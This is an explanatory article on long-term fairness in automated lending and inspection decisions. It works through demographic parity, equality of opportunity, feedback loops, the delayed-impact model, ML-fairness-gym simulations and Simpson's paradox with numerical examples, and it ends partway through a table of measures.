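# Long-run fairness in lending and attention allocation: judging decision rules that change the people and data they act on

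## Why a rule that is fair today may not be fair over time

Research on long-term fairness in automated decisions examines whether a decision rule treats groups fairly over many rounds of use. A decision rule is the fixed or learned procedure that turns what an organisation knows about a person or place into a decision. Most work on fair algorithms applies the rule only once, to a set of past cases, and compares the results across groups. In *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning*, Gohar, Tang and colleagues (2024) call this static fairness, because it assumes that the population and the system around it stay constant. The assumption fails when decisions change the people who come up for the next decision, or the records from which the organisation learns.

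One of the two standard examples is a bank that lends repeatedly to the same population. Each applicant has a credit score, which summarises how likely they are to repay, and the bank lends to everyone at or above a threshold. The threshold may be the same for all or differ by group. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) point out in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* that group-specific thresholds may face legal challenges. However, some fairness criteria can rarely be met without them.

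The other case is an agency that has fewer inspectors than sites to watch, such as factories, restaurants or city districts. In each round, the agency assigns its inspectors to sites. Incidents occur at every site at some rate, but the agency learns only of those its inspectors find.

### Two static criteria, worked through

A static criterion is a fairness test that is computed on decisions made at one time and assumes a fixed population. Suppose that ten people from each of two groups apply for a loan. Eight in group 1 would repay, and four in group 2. The bank sets the same threshold of 600 for both groups. Seven members of group 1 clear it, and six of them would repay. Three members of group 2 clear it, and two of them would repay.

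The approval rate is the share of applicants who get a loan, here 70% in group 1 and 30% in group 2. The true positive rate is the same share among only the applicants who would repay, here six of eight (75%) in group 1 and two of four (50%) in group 2. The bank can raise both rates for group 2 by lowering that group's threshold.

| Group | Threshold | Loans made | Would repay | Would default | Approval rate | True positive rate |
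|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 7 | 6 | 1 | 70% | 75% |
| 2 | 600 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 30% | 50% |
| 2 | 560 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 50% | 75% |
| 2 | 520 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 70% | 100% |

Demographic parity requires the bank to approve the same share of applicants in each group. Equality of opportunity requires equal true positive rates, meaning that the bank approves the same share of the applicants in each group who would repay. If group 1's threshold stays at 600, the bank meets the first criterion by setting group 2's threshold at 520 and the second by setting it at 560, so no threshold for group 2 meets both.

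In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed equality of opportunity because they found demographic parity seriously flawed. A bank that could foresee every repayment would approve eight people in group 1 and four in group 2. It would make no mistakes and have a true positive rate of 100% in both groups, yet it would violate demographic parity. Demographic parity also lets a bank choose carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as it approves the same percentage of each. This can happen without ill will when the bank has little data on one group.

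Equality of opportunity also has a gap, because it doesn't require the groups to have equal lending rates among people who would default. With thresholds of 600 and 560, the bank lends to one of the two would-be defaulters in group 1 and two of the six in group 2. Equalised odds, a stricter criterion from Hardt and colleagues, also requires those rates to match, so the bank fails it.

All these criteria are what Hardt and colleagues call oblivious, meaning that they depend only on the joint distribution of decisions, outcomes and group membership. Two lenders with the same distribution therefore score the same, regardless of what produced it or what happens to the applicants afterwards.

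### Population feedback and data feedback

No real bank could fill in that table, because it never learns which rejected applicants would have repaid. By the time it knows how its loans turned out, the borrowers' scores have also changed since they applied.

Population feedback is the effect of decisions on the people or places they are about. In lending, a repaid loan raises the borrower's score and a default lowers it. When the bank in the example lowers group 2's threshold from 600 to 560, it gains two borrowers, one who repays and one who defaults. Suppose a repayment adds 40 points and a default takes away 80. The two extra loans then lower the average score of the ten applicants by four points, in the same round in which the bank achieves equality of opportunity. If a repayment instead added 80 points and a default took away 40, the average would rise by four, but the true positive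 rate would still be 75%. An inspection has a similar effect when it leads a factory owner to repair a dangerous machine, because the factory has fewer accidents in later rounds.

Data feedback is the effect of decisions on what enters the records. The bank sees repayment or default only among people it lent to, which statisticians call selective labels. The agency records incidents only where someone looked. Suppose two districts each have ten incidents a month, and each inspector finds two different ones. With three inspectors in one district and one in the other, the agency records six incidents in the first and two in the second, even though both had ten. If it treats these records as the true counts, it has a reason to send even more inspectors to the district that already has more.

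Better data collection can reduce data feedback but not population feedback. The agency can send an inspector to a neglected district at random, and the bank can make a few loans below its threshold to see whether they are repaid. But even if the bank knew every applicant's repayment probability exactly, defaulting would still lower a borrower's credit score.

Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, divide the matter more finely. They reviewed 24 papers and sorted the loops by the part of the decision process that the decision affects:

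- who applies at all, as when members of a group with low admission rates stop applying to a college;
- what people are actually like, as when a news feed shifts its readers' opinions;
- what an observer can measure about them, such as a credit score;
- the outcome itself, as when a lender charges a risky applicant more interest and so makes default likelier;
- the data on which the organisation trains its prediction model.

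The last of these is data feedback, and the other four are broadly population feedback, though one kind can trigger the other. In one example from Pagan and colleagues, speech-recognition products work badly for non-native speakers, who stop using them. The products then collect training data mostly from native speakers and become even worse for non-native speakers. Pagan and colleagues also found that feedback can reduce a bias as well as reinforce it.

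Pagan and colleagues treat a credit score as a measurement of someone's ability to repay, separate from the ability itself. The lending simulations assume the two are the same. In the model of Liu and colleagues, the probability of repayment depends only on the score, so a borrower who loses points becomes a worse risk by definition. Some real defaults surely damage a person's finances, but others may affect little beyond the credit record, and in those cases the model overstates the harm.

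Either kind of feedback undermines the usual test of a system, which holds back part of the historical data and compares error rates across groups. Srinivasan (2020), in *ML-fairness-gym*, notes that several widely used fairness toolkits do this. A lender's historical data may lack the people it always refused, and the system's decisions will change the applicants it assesses after launch.

### The 2020 study and its software

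*Fairness is not static* (D'Amour, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2020) studies this problem by simulation. The paper came from a team at Google and was presented at the FAT* conference, now called FAccT. It argues for simulation because machine-learning research is organised around fixed data sets, which do not change in response to decisions. Liu and colleagues had used mathematical analysis to work out how a single round of lending changes a group's scores, but exact solutions become hard to find over many rounds with a bank that adjusts as it goes. Researchers can still simulate these cases. They can also compare two rules by running each for a hundred rounds from the same starting population, which they cannot do with real borrowers.

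The team extended three problems that other researchers had studied: bank lending, the allocation of attention, and college admissions. In the admissions problem, applicants can improve their apparent qualifications, but this is harder for some than for others.

They mainly argue that analyzing a fixed data set, or a single step, gives an incomplete picture of a decision rule's long-run effects. A rule can meet a fairness criterion in every round and still produce results over many rounds that the criterion does not reveal.

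Liu and colleagues considered running their model over many periods but chose not to, partly because economic conditions might eventually outweigh anything the lender does. This seems a good reason not to read long simulations as forecasts. However, a hundred simulated rounds show what a rule would do if nothing else changed, which is still useful for comparing two rules.

The team released its code as Google's *ML-fairness-gym* (2019), a set of components for building simple simulations of this sort. The name refers to OpenAI Gym, a toolkit in which learning programs practise in simulated surroundings. The release also contains a fourth scenario, on infectious disease, from a companion paper. The documentation page *Environments* describes the scenarios as toy examples and warns that good performance in them is in no way enough to certify a real system. ML-fairness-gym's *Frequently Asked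 Questions (FAQ)* recommends using the simulations alongside real data and field tests, and rules out leaderboards because different notions of fairness are often hard to compare. Google does not officially support the software, and as of late 2025 its public repository had not changed since March 2023, so anyone who builds on it today will probably have to maintain it themselves.

Researchers still use the two cases, even though the code has fallen out of use. *FairSense* (2025) simulates loan lending and predictive policing, along with a system that scores patients for opioid risk. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) studies lending, starting from real credit-score data. But according to *Simulating Eutopia*, a 2026 conference paper on lending and wealth, most of the literature still assumes that people do not change their behaviour in response to predictions, and measures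 bias in current predictions rather than in their consequences.

### Agent, environment, observation, metric

Every simulation in ML-fairness-gym has the same four parts. The agent makes the decisions, and here it is the bank with its decision rule. The environment is everything outside the agent: the applicants, their scores, and the chance events that determine whether they repay. An observation is the part of the environment that the agent can see. A metric is a calculation on the simulation's full history.

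A round of lending begins when the environment draws an applicant from one of the groups. The bank observes the applicant's score and group, then accepts or rejects the applicant. If the bank accepts, the environment draws whether the applicant repays, using the repayment probability for that score, and then moves the score up or down. The next applicant comes from this slightly altered population. In the inspection case, the action is to divide inspectors among sites, the environment draws the incidents, and the observation contains only the incidents that inspectors found.

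In a simulation, metrics can be calculated from information hidden from the agent, such as whether a rejected applicant would have repaid or how many incidents went unnoticed at a site nobody visited. A researcher can therefore compare the bank's estimate of its true positive rate with the real one, and the difference directly measures the harm from data feedback. The environment has no built-in judgement about fairness. The user chooses the metrics, and the ML-fairness-gym documentation encourages using several.

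The mathematical form of this loop is a Markov decision process, and *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey of the data that fairness researchers use, describes the software in those terms. Gohar and colleagues define such a process by six items:

- a set of states S, the possible conditions of the environment;
- a set of actions A, such as accept and reject;
- an initial distribution ρ, which gives the probability of each starting state;
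- a transition function T, which gives the probability of each next state for a given state and action;
- a reward function R, such as the bank's profit in a round;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which sets how much later rewards count.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so the state must include everything relevant from the past. If a second default lowers a borrower's score more than a first, the state has to include the number of earlier defaults, or the model will get the second drop wrong. When the agent sees only part of the state, as the bank and the agency do, the problem is, strictly speaking, a partially observable Markov decision process, which is harder to solve.

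A decision rule, which this literature calls a policy, assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every state. The standard aim is to find the policy with the highest expected value of

R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …

where s₀ and a₀ are the state and action in the opening round, s₁ and a₁ those in the next, and so on. With γ = 0 only the present round counts, and the best policy takes whatever profit is available now. With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred rounds away still counts for about 37% of its value, so a bank may gain by turning down a loan that would be slightly profitable today if a default would spoil a good customer for years. It would do so for the sake of its profits. The borrowers' scores matter to this bank only as far as they affect its later income, unless the designer writes them into the reward or adds a constraint that protects them.

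## Writing a lending system down as a loop

To simulate the lending loop, a modeller needs numbers for the scores in each group, the chance that an applicant with a given score repays, the bank's gains and losses, and how far a score moves afterwards. Liu and colleagues supply these for a single round, in a model small enough to work through by hand. The 2020 simulations repeat much the same round many times.

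### One round of lending

Applicants belong to one of two groups. Group j makes up a share gⱼ of all applicants, and a fraction πⱼ(x) of its members have score x. An applicant with score x repays with probability ρ(x), which rises with x. The decision rule τⱼ(x) is the probability that the bank lends to a member of group j with score x. If the bank uses a threshold, τⱼ(x) is 1 above it and 0 below it.

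The bank gains u₊ if a borrower repays and loses money on a default, so u₋ is a negative number. Its expected profit on a loan at score x is

u(x) = u₊ρ(x) + u₋(1 − ρ(x))

The borrower's score rises by c₊ after repayment and changes by c₋, also negative, after default. The expected score change has the same form:

Δ(x) = c₊ρ(x) + c₋(1 − ρ(x))

Adding this up over everyone in the group who gets a loan gives the change in the group's average score:

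Δμⱼ = Σₓ πⱼ(x) τⱼ(x) Δ(x)

Refused applicants add nothing to the sum, because Liu and colleagues assume that a refusal leaves their score unchanged. The bank's total profit is found by replacing Δ(x) with u(x), weighting each group by its share gⱼ and adding the two groups together. Both calculations therefore cover the same loans, but the bank's measures profit and the borrowers' measures change in score.

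The group improves if Δμⱼ is positive, stagnates if it is zero, and declines if it is negative. Liu and colleagues also call decline active harm. A rule causes relative harm when the group's average ends up lower than it would have under the profit-maximising bank. A group can improve and suffer relative harm at the same time.

### Two break-even points

Suppose the bank gains 1 on a repayment and loses 4 on a default. Its expected profit on a loan repaid with probability ρ is ρ − 4(1 − ρ) = 5ρ − 4, so it breaks even at ρ = 0.8. Suppose also that the borrower's score rises by 75 points after repayment and falls by 150 after default. The expected change in score is 75ρ − 150(1 − ρ) = 225ρ − 150, which is zero at ρ = 2/3.

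When borrowers' chance of repaying is between 2/3 and 0.8, extra loans lose the bank money but raise scores on average. If ten borrowers each have a 0.7 chance of repaying, on average seven repay and three default, so the bank loses 5 and the ten scores rise by a total of 75 points. If the chance is 0.6, the bank loses 10 on average and the scores fall by 150 points.

Liu and colleagues assume throughout that the credit score at which the bank breaks even is higher than the score at which a loan, on average, leaves the borrower's score unchanged. They reason that a bank loses the amount it lent when a borrower defaults but earns only the interest when one repays. Under this assumption, a profit-maximising bank never causes a decline in average scores, because it makes no loan that would on average lower the borrower's score.

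The assumption matters because a lender that charged enough interest to gain 1 on each repayment and lose only 1 on each default would break even at a repayment probability of 0.5. It would profit from borrowers with repayment probabilities between 0.5 and 2/3, even though its loans would lower their scores on average. Anyone modeling expensive short-term credit should probably not assume that profit-seeking is harmless to borrowers.

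### Average score change against approval rate

The break-even points apply to single loans, so the effect on a group depends on how many of its members lie on each side of them. The table shows two invented groups, using the profits and score changes from the example above. Group 2 is disadvantaged.

| Repayment probability | Bank's expected profit | Expected score change | Share of group 1 | Share of group 2 |
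|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | +0.5 | +52.5 | 80% | 20% |
| 0.7 | −0.5 | +7.5 | 10% | 20% |
| 0.5 | −1.5 | −37.5 | 5% | 30% |
| 0.3 | −2.5 | −82.5 | 5% | 30% |

The profit-maximising bank lends only to people in the top row, so it approves 80% of group 1 and 20% of group 2. Group 2's average score rises by 20% of 52.5, or 10.5 points.

As the bank lowers group 2's threshold, the average gain peaks at 12 points, at an approval rate of 40%. Beyond that rate, the bank is adding borrowers whose scores fall on average, so the gain falls to 10.5 points at 44% and 0.75 at 70%. It reaches zero just short of 71%, and if the bank lends to everyone, the average score drops by 24 points.

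Liu and colleagues call the graph of these values the outcome curve. It always bends this way because a bank with a threshold approves the best applicants first, so each further borrower is at least as risky as the last. They also prove that, for a given approval rate, no rule gives the bank more profit or the group a higher average score than a threshold does. They can therefore describe a decision rule by each group's approval rate alone.

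The curve for group 2 has four ranges. Below 20%, the group suffers relative harm because the bank refuses people whom a profit-maximising bank would accept. From 20% to 44%, the group does better than under the profit-maximising bank. From 44% to 71%, it suffers relative harm again because the bank makes too many loans, though the group's average still rises. Above 71%, the average falls.

A group's average can hide losses to individual members. At the best approval rate of 40%, eight of every hundred members of group 2 are expected to default and lose 150 points each. Liu and colleagues leave the spread of outcomes and the effects on individuals to later work.

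### When a fairness criterion helps and when it harms

Demographic parity requires the bank to approve both groups at the same rate. Up to 20%, every loan in either group is profitable. From 20% to 40%, each new borrower from group 1 earns the bank 0.5 and each new borrower from group 2 costs it 0.5, so the bank raises the rate further only if group 1 is larger. From 40% to 70%, each new borrower from group 2 costs 1.5, so group 1 must be more than three times as large. From 70% to 80%, group 1 must be more than five times as large.

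The equal-opportunity bank does the same kind of calculation but raises the two true positive rates together instead of the approval rates. The table gives the result for four population shares.

| Group 2's share of applicants | Demographic parity: approval rate in both groups | Group 2's score change | Equality of opportunity: approval rates, group 1 and group 2 | Group 2's score change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
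| 10% | 80% | −7.5 | 77% and 70% | +0.75 |
| 20% | 70% | +0.75 | 77% and 70% | +0.75 |
| 30% | 40% | +12 | 53% and 40% | +12 |
| 60% | 20% | +10.5 | 30% and 20% | +10.5 |

The rows differ only in the size of the groups. When group 2 is small, the bank can afford to lose money on it, so it lends there at close to the rate that suits group 1, which hurts group 2's scores. When group 2 is large, those losses would be too expensive, so the bank complies by refusing good applicants from group 1.

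In the 30% row, demographic parity gives group 2 its best possible result, but the bank halves its lending to group 1, whose average gain falls from 42 points to 21. Reporting only group 2's scores would make demographic parity look like a success and hide group 1's smaller gain.

Liu and colleagues prove general versions of these results. Either criterion can bring improvement, stagnation or decline, and either can do better or worse than the profit-maximising bank. The same is true if the bank merely pays a penalty for unequal rates. In the example, equality of opportunity is the more cautious criterion, though it too causes a decline once group 2's share falls below about 9%. Liu and colleagues show that it is reliably safer than demographic parity when the two groups' score distributions have the same shape but different averages, repayment probability rises linearly with the score, and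 lending to everyone above the disadvantaged group's average would raise that average. They also find cases where demographic parity brings improvement and equality of opportunity brings decline, so neither criterion is better in general.

Equality of opportunity can also do harm by reducing lending. Suppose half of group 2 has a repayment probability of 0.9 and the other half 0.3, while group 1 has 60% of its members at 0.9 and 40% at 0.7. The profit-maximising bank approves 50% of group 2 and 60% of group 1. Yet group 2 has the higher true positive rate, 75% against 66%, because so few of its rejected members would have repaid. If group 2 is a minority, the most profitable way to equalise these rates is to cut its approval rate from 50% to 44%, even though that rate was already the lower of the two. Group 2's average gain then drops from about 26 points to 23. Demographic parity can't cause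 this harm, since under it the bank never lends less to the disadvantaged group than it would if it were only maximising profit.

The case for fairness criteria is stronger when the bank underestimates the scores of a disadvantaged group, because a profit-maximising bank then lends to that group too little. A fairness criterion can therefore raise the group's approval rate further before it does damage.

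The bank could also try to raise group 2's scores directly. Liu and colleagues propose choosing the rule that most raises the disadvantaged group's average score while keeping the loss of profit under a fixed limit. In the example, the bank would approve 40% of group 2 and leave group 1 at 80%. Group 2 would gain its maximum of 12 points at any population share, group 1 would lose nothing, and the bank would lose 10 units of profit per hundred applicants from group 2. However, the bank needs reasonably accurate estimates of the score changes Δ(x), or it would aim for the wrong approval rate.

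### The experiment on credit scores

Liu and colleagues tried the model on 301,536 credit scores from the credit bureau TransUnion, which dated from 2003 and ranged from 300 to 850. They compared black and non-Hispanic white borrowers and set their population shares at 18% and 82%. The data supplied the distribution of scores in each group and the repayment probability at each score. A person counted as defaulting if they fell at least 90 days behind on at least one account over the following 18 to 24 months.

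They set the score changes at +75 and −150, as in the example, and modelled two banks. One bank stood to lose 4 on a default for every 1 it could gain on a repaid loan. For that bank, demographic parity led to so many loans that the average score of black borrowers fell. Equal opportunity and profit maximisation produced similar score changes for that group, and neither caused a decline.

The other bank lost 10 on a default for every 1 it gained on a repayment, so it needed a repayment probability of about 0.91 to break even. None of the three rules caused scores to decline. A bank this strict refuses more people in both groups, so even when it approves both at equal rates, it lends less than the level at which scores start to fall. Liu and colleagues add that fairness criteria may serve the minority better here, because without them the bank turns away many people who would benefit from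 a loan.

The experiment is good evidence that the harmful case can arise in a realistic population, but much weaker evidence about what would happen to real borrowers. The score distributions are real, but the researchers chose the gains and losses, and nobody measured how scores changed after a loan. The experiment also counts a default on any account a person held, which may not reliably predict whether they would repay one additional loan. The code is in Liu's *delayedimpact*, so readers can try other values.

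### From one round to many

D'Amour and colleagues (2020) extend this single round to a sequence. Yu, Qin and colleagues (2022) restate the rules in *Policy Optimization with Advantage Regularization for Long-Term Fairness in Decision Systems*. Scores are whole numbers from 1 to a maximum, which is 7 in their experiments. One applicant arrives at each step and is equally likely to come from either group. The bank's reward at each step is the change in its cash balance. As in the single round, a rejected applicant's score does not change.

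*Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Bisimulation Metrics* (2024) gives numbers for a re-implementation of the same environment. Repayment probabilities rise in steps of 0.1, from 0.3 at the lowest of seven scores to 0.9 at the highest. The groups start with unequal score distributions. With the break-even points from the example, the bank would profit only at the top score and break even at the score just below it.

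Several of these rules look harmless in one round but have large effects over many. One sets the size of the score changes. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* moves a score up one step on repayment and down one on default, so a borrower's expected score change is zero at a repayment probability of 0.5, instead of 2/3 as in Liu and colleagues' experiment. A loan to someone with a repayment probability of 0.6 therefore raises the average score here, but lowers it in their experiment.

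The limits of the scale also affect how lending changes scores. WhyNot, a software package that includes a runnable version of Liu and colleagues' model, keeps every score between 300 and 850. A borrower at 850 gains no points by repaying and loses 150 by defaulting, so any loan to that borrower lowers their expected score.

If rejection leaves a borrower's score unchanged, a bank can eventually lose all its customers. Suppose the seven scores have repayment probabilities from 0.3 to 0.9, each loan moves the score one step up or down, and the bank always lends from score 5 upwards. A borrower who drops to 4 gets no more loans, so the score can never recover. Even the best borrowers sometimes default, so everyone eventually falls below the threshold if the simulation runs long enough. Someone who starts at 5 receives about 108 loans on average before dropping to 4. This result depends on the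 rule about rejection, since real people can rebuild a score in other ways, such as by paying off other debts.

According to Yu and colleagues, the 2020 study gives the equal-opportunity bank the true distribution of scores in both groups and the exact repayment probabilities. This largely removes data feedback from that bank's decisions, so population feedback can be studied alone.

### What the modeller had to choose

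Whoever builds such a simulation has to settle at least the following:

- who applies, and how often each group does;
- whether repayment depends on anything besides the score;
- how far a score moves after repayment, default or rejection, and where the scale ends;
- what the bank gains, what it loses and what it knows;
- which decisions the bank can make, here only yes or no, with no choice of interest rate or loan size;
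- what counts as a good result for a group.

The last of these is partly an ethical decision. In *The Long Arc of Fairness*, Schwöbel and Remmers (2022) ask modellers to state separately the ethical goal, the formal measure that stands for it, and the effects they expect a decision to have later on. People can then debate the goal publicly and philosophically, and use data and expert knowledge to assess the expected effects. In Srinivasan's example, the equal-opportunity bank leaves group 2 with lower credit scores but more loans over many rounds than the profit-maximising bank does, so which bank does better depends on whether one measures credit scores or loans.

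The remaining choices are about cause and effect, and a causal diagram shows them clearly. It has one node for each quantity and an arrow from each cause to its effect. In *Causal Modeling for Fairness in Dynamical Systems*, Creager, Madras and colleagues (2020) redraw Liu and colleagues' model in this form. Each node also has an equation that lists everything that can influence it. In the table, A is the applicant's group, X the score, T the bank's decision and Y whether the applicant would repay if given a loan. The U terms stand for chance.

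| Equation | Meaning | Assumption it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| X = f(A, U) | Starting scores differ by group | The reasons for the difference are outside the model |
| T = f(X, A, U) | The bank decides from score and group | The bank uses no other information |
| Y = f(X, A, U) | Score, group and chance determine repayment | T is absent, so the bank's decision cannot make default more or less likely |
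| New score = X + c with a loan, X without | The score moves by a fixed amount c, which depends on Y | A rejection changes nothing |

The arrows in such a diagram can't form a circle, so a loop has to be unrolled in time. Each round adds a copy of the diagram with its own decision and repayment, and the new score from one round becomes the X of the next.

The third row involves a choice that is easy to miss in the formulas, which is whether to include an arrow from A to Y. In Liu and colleagues' theory, repayment depends only on the score, so there is no such arrow. In their experiment on credit scores, they add one by letting the repayment probability at a given score differ by race to match the data. They suggest that the scores may be wrong by different amounts in the two groups. If so, the arrow belongs instead between a person's real creditworthiness and the score the bank sees.

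Creager and colleagues acknowledge the objection that the arrow from group to score treats race as a cause of someone's social position, when society assigns race in the first place. They also doubt that a refusal leaves an applicant unaffected, since going without a loan can create financial trouble. *Simulating Eutopia* changes a different part of the structure by letting a group's application rate respond to the bank's past decisions.

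With a diagram and equations, the modeller can also test a new decision rule by replacing the equation for T and leaving the others unchanged. Changes made by actors other than the bank can be tested the same way. Creager and colleagues added a credit bureau that turns a person's real creditworthiness into a reported score, and had it raise every score below 600 to 600. The change applied to both groups and made minority applicants more likely to get loans. But whenever the bank's threshold for the minority group was below 600, the group's average outcome got worse, because the bank was now lending to people with inflated scores who were unlikely to repay. Demographic parity was more sensitive to the change than equality of opportunity, because it led the bank to lend to more of these people.

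Creager and colleagues then used the diagram to test what happens if the modeller gets repayment wrong. They simulated the equal-opportunity bank for several rounds with the correct repayment probabilities for each group, and again with a single set for both groups. In one version of this error, only the bank used the pooled probabilities, to set its thresholds. In the other, the simulated borrowers also repaid at the pooled rates. The bank's profit hardly changed in either version, but the groups' score changes were more sensitive to the error, especially in the second. A bank that checks its model only against its own accounts could therefore be quite wrong about its effect on borrowers without noticing.

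## Comparing two lending rules over many rounds

In their lending experiment, D'Amour and colleagues let a profit-maximising bank and an equal-opportunity bank lend to the same starting population. The equal-opportunity bank must equalise the two groups' true positive rates at every step. Group 2, again the disadvantaged group, starts with a lower average credit score.

Srinivasan introduces the problem as one in which a bank learns its thresholds from past loans and their outcomes. The experiment's code instead describes the lender as a "threshold agent with oracle access to distributional data", and a single setting switches it from maximising profit to equal opportunity. Both banks therefore probably had the exact score distributions and repayment probabilities that Yu and colleagues report for the equal-opportunity bank. If so, the banks differ only in their objectives. A real lender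 has to estimate the distributions and probabilities, and would often fail to equalise true positive rates even in the current round.

The team tracked each group's score distribution, the bank's cash, the true positive rates and the running total of loans to each group. They also tracked each group's average credit, measured as its average probability of repayment.

The equal-opportunity bank made more loans to group 2 than the profit-maximising bank did, but it also left a wider credit gap between the groups. It equalised true positive rates at every step, but the rates for the whole run were unequal. Srinivasan shows these results as curves and describes the extra lending only as "significantly more" loans. The experiment therefore shows the direction of each effect under one set of assumptions, but a lender can't use it to work out how many points of credit score are lost for each extra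 loan.

### Why group 2 gets more loans and a wider gap

Repayment in the model depends only on the score, so the profit-maximising bank uses the same score threshold for both groups. A larger share of group 2's borrowers who would repay fall below that threshold, so the group has a lower true positive rate. To equalise the rates, the equal-opportunity bank can lower group 2's threshold, raise group 1's, or do some of each. When it lowers group 2's threshold, the new borrowers are riskier than any it already served in that group. A larger share of them default, and the scores of those who default fall.

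In an invented example, each borrower has one of five credit scores, with repayment probabilities of 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 90%. A repayment moves the borrower up one score and a default moves them down one, as far as the scale allows. The bank gains 1 on a repayment and loses 1 on a default, so lending is profitable on average from the 60% score upwards. Everyone applies for a loan in every round, and group 1 has twice as many members as group 2. Of every 100 members of group 1, 80 start at the 80% score and 20 at the 40% score. Of every 100 members of group 2, 30 start at the 80% score, 10 at the 60% score and 60 at the 40% score.

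On average, 72 of the 100 people in group 1 would repay, and the profit-maximising bank approves 64 of those 72, or 89%. In group 2, 54 would repay, and the bank approves 30 of them, or 56%. The equal-opportunity bank keeps the same approvals in group 1, because turning away profitable borrowers there would cost more than lending to risky ones in group 2. It raises the approval rate among group 2's repayers to 89% by also lending to 45 of the 60 people at the 40% score. Of these 45, 18 repay and rise to the 60% score, while 27 default and drop to the 20% score.

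| Round and bank | Loans per 100 members of group 2 | Group 1's average repayment probability afterwards | Group 2's average afterwards | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 72.0% | 54.0% | 18.0 |
| Round 1, profit-maximising | 40 | 75.2% | 55.6% | 19.6 |
| Round 1, equal-opportunity | 85 | 75.2% | 53.8% | 21.4 |
| Round 2, profit-maximising | 36 | 75.2% | 55.8% | 19.4 |
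| Round 2, equal-opportunity | 72 | 75.2% | 54.0% | 21.2 |

The equal-opportunity bank makes about twice as many loans to group 2 in each round as the profit-maximising bank, and the gap between the groups is nearly two points wider. But the gap also grows under the profit-maximising bank, because group 1 began with more people for whom a loan was a good bet. Anyone who simulated only the equal-opportunity bank would blame it for the whole 3.4-point increase in round 1, though nearly half of that would also have happened under the profit-maximising bank.

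As in a single round, the result depends on the repayment chance at which the bank breaks even and the chance at which a borrower's score is expected to stay the same. Here both are 50%, and the new borrowers have a 40% chance of repaying. If the bank had needed a 70% chance to break even and the new borrowers had a 60% chance, the same policy would have given group 2 more loans and higher scores. So the 2020 result shows that access and credit scores can conflict, and a lender has to check whether they do among its own applicants.

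### Loans or credit scores as the measure of welfare

The best argument for judging the two banks by loans is that people apply because they need the money, perhaps for a car to get to work or stock for a shop. A credit score is useful to them mainly for getting credit. Judging a bank by scores also rewards it for excluding people. In this model, a bank that refuses everyone leaves every score unchanged, so it would rank above any bank whose loans to poorer applicants lowered their average score. Under the profit-maximising bank in the example, the 60 people at the 40% score can never raise it, because they never get a loan. Under the equal-opportunity bank, some of them repay and become customers any bank would want. After two rounds of its lending, 52 of every 100 members of group 2 have a score at which the profit-maximising bank would lend, compared with 34 after two rounds under the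 profit-maximising bank.

The best argument for judging by scores is that a loan count gives a ruinous loan the same weight as a good one. Over the two rounds, the equal-opportunity bank makes 81 more loans per 100 members of group 2 than the profit-maximising bank, and 45 of them end in default. It leaves 38 people at the lowest score, while the profit-maximising bank leaves none. A low score can also keep a person from borrowing from other lenders for years, which a short-run count of one bank's loans doesn't measure.

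Counting repaid loans and defaults separately removes much of the disagreement. The equal-opportunity bank then has 36 more repaid loans and 45 more defaults, which is a poor exchange if a default hurts a borrower more than a repaid loan helps. If it had 36 more repaid loans and only five more defaults, most people would probably accept the exchange. How many repaid loans justify one default is a moral question that can't be settled by simulation.

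*One Threshold Doesn't Fit All* (Meursault, Moulton and colleagues, 2022), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, sorts people roughly into winners, losers and neutral cases. Borrowers who repay are winners. Borrowers who default are losers, as are applicants who would have repaid but were refused. Refused applicants who would have defaulted are neutral. In the lending simulations, by contrast, refusal does not harm even applicants who would have repaid. The paper's scheme still ignores loan terms, and the researchers acknowledge that approval on much more onerous terms may not make someone better off.

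### Equal in every year, unequal in total

The experiment's other finding concerns arithmetic that can mislead a lender even if nobody's score changes. Suppose a lender achieves equal true positive rates for groups A and B in each of two years.

| | Group A: approved, of those who would repay | Rate | Group B: approved, of those who would repay | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 50 of 100 | 50% | 10 of 20 | 50% |
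| Year 2 | 90 of 100 | 90% | 180 of 200 | 90% |
| Both years | 140 of 200 | 70% | 190 of 220 | 86% |

The total is a weighted average of the yearly rates. If nₜ is the number of people in a group who would repay in year t, and rₜ is the share of them who get a loan, the rate over all years is

(n₁r₁ + n₂r₂ + …) / (n₁ + n₂ + …)

Half of group A's good applicants came in the strict year, so its total rate is 70%, halfway between 50% and 90%. Only one in eleven of group B's good applicants came that year, so its total rate is about 86%. When the two groups' rates match every year, their total rates are sure to match if the yearly rate never changes, or if both groups' good applicants are spread over the years in the same proportions. Population feedback tends to break both conditions, because lending changes how many people in each group would repay and the bank moves its thresholds in response.

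Srinivasan calls this an instance of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every part of the data disappears or reverses in the whole. With a small change to the example, the pattern fully reverses. If the lender had approved 52 and 91 of group A's good applicants in the two years, A would have been ahead in both years but behind overall, 71.5% to 86%.

Whether the gap between 70% and 86% is unfair depends on why the groups applied when they did. If a recession made the lender strict with everyone in year 1, and most of group B happened to apply later, no applicant did worse than others who applied at the same time. If the lender relaxed its standards because group B had begun to apply in large numbers, members of group A who were refused in year 1 have a complaint that is not visible in the yearly rates.

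Totals can hide just as much. If a lender approved 80 of 100 good applicants from group B in year 1 and 60 of 100 in year 2, its total approval rate for them would be 70%, the same as for group A. But it would have favoured B by 30 points in year 1 and A by 30 points in year 2.

ML-fairness-gym's documentation mentions Simpson's paradox when it advises users to choose the level of aggregation carefully and consider how splitting results affects sample size. In this table, group B's rate in year 1 is based on only 20 people, so its standard error is about 11 percentage points. A lender could be treating the groups quite differently that year without the yearly figures reliably showing it.

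### Which measures to report

A per-step measure describes one round, a cumulative measure adds up all rounds so far, and an end-state measure describes the population when the run stops.

| Measure | Example | Question it answers | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-step | True positive rate in each round | Did the bank treat this round's good applicants alike? | How many people were involved, and what the loans did to later rounds |
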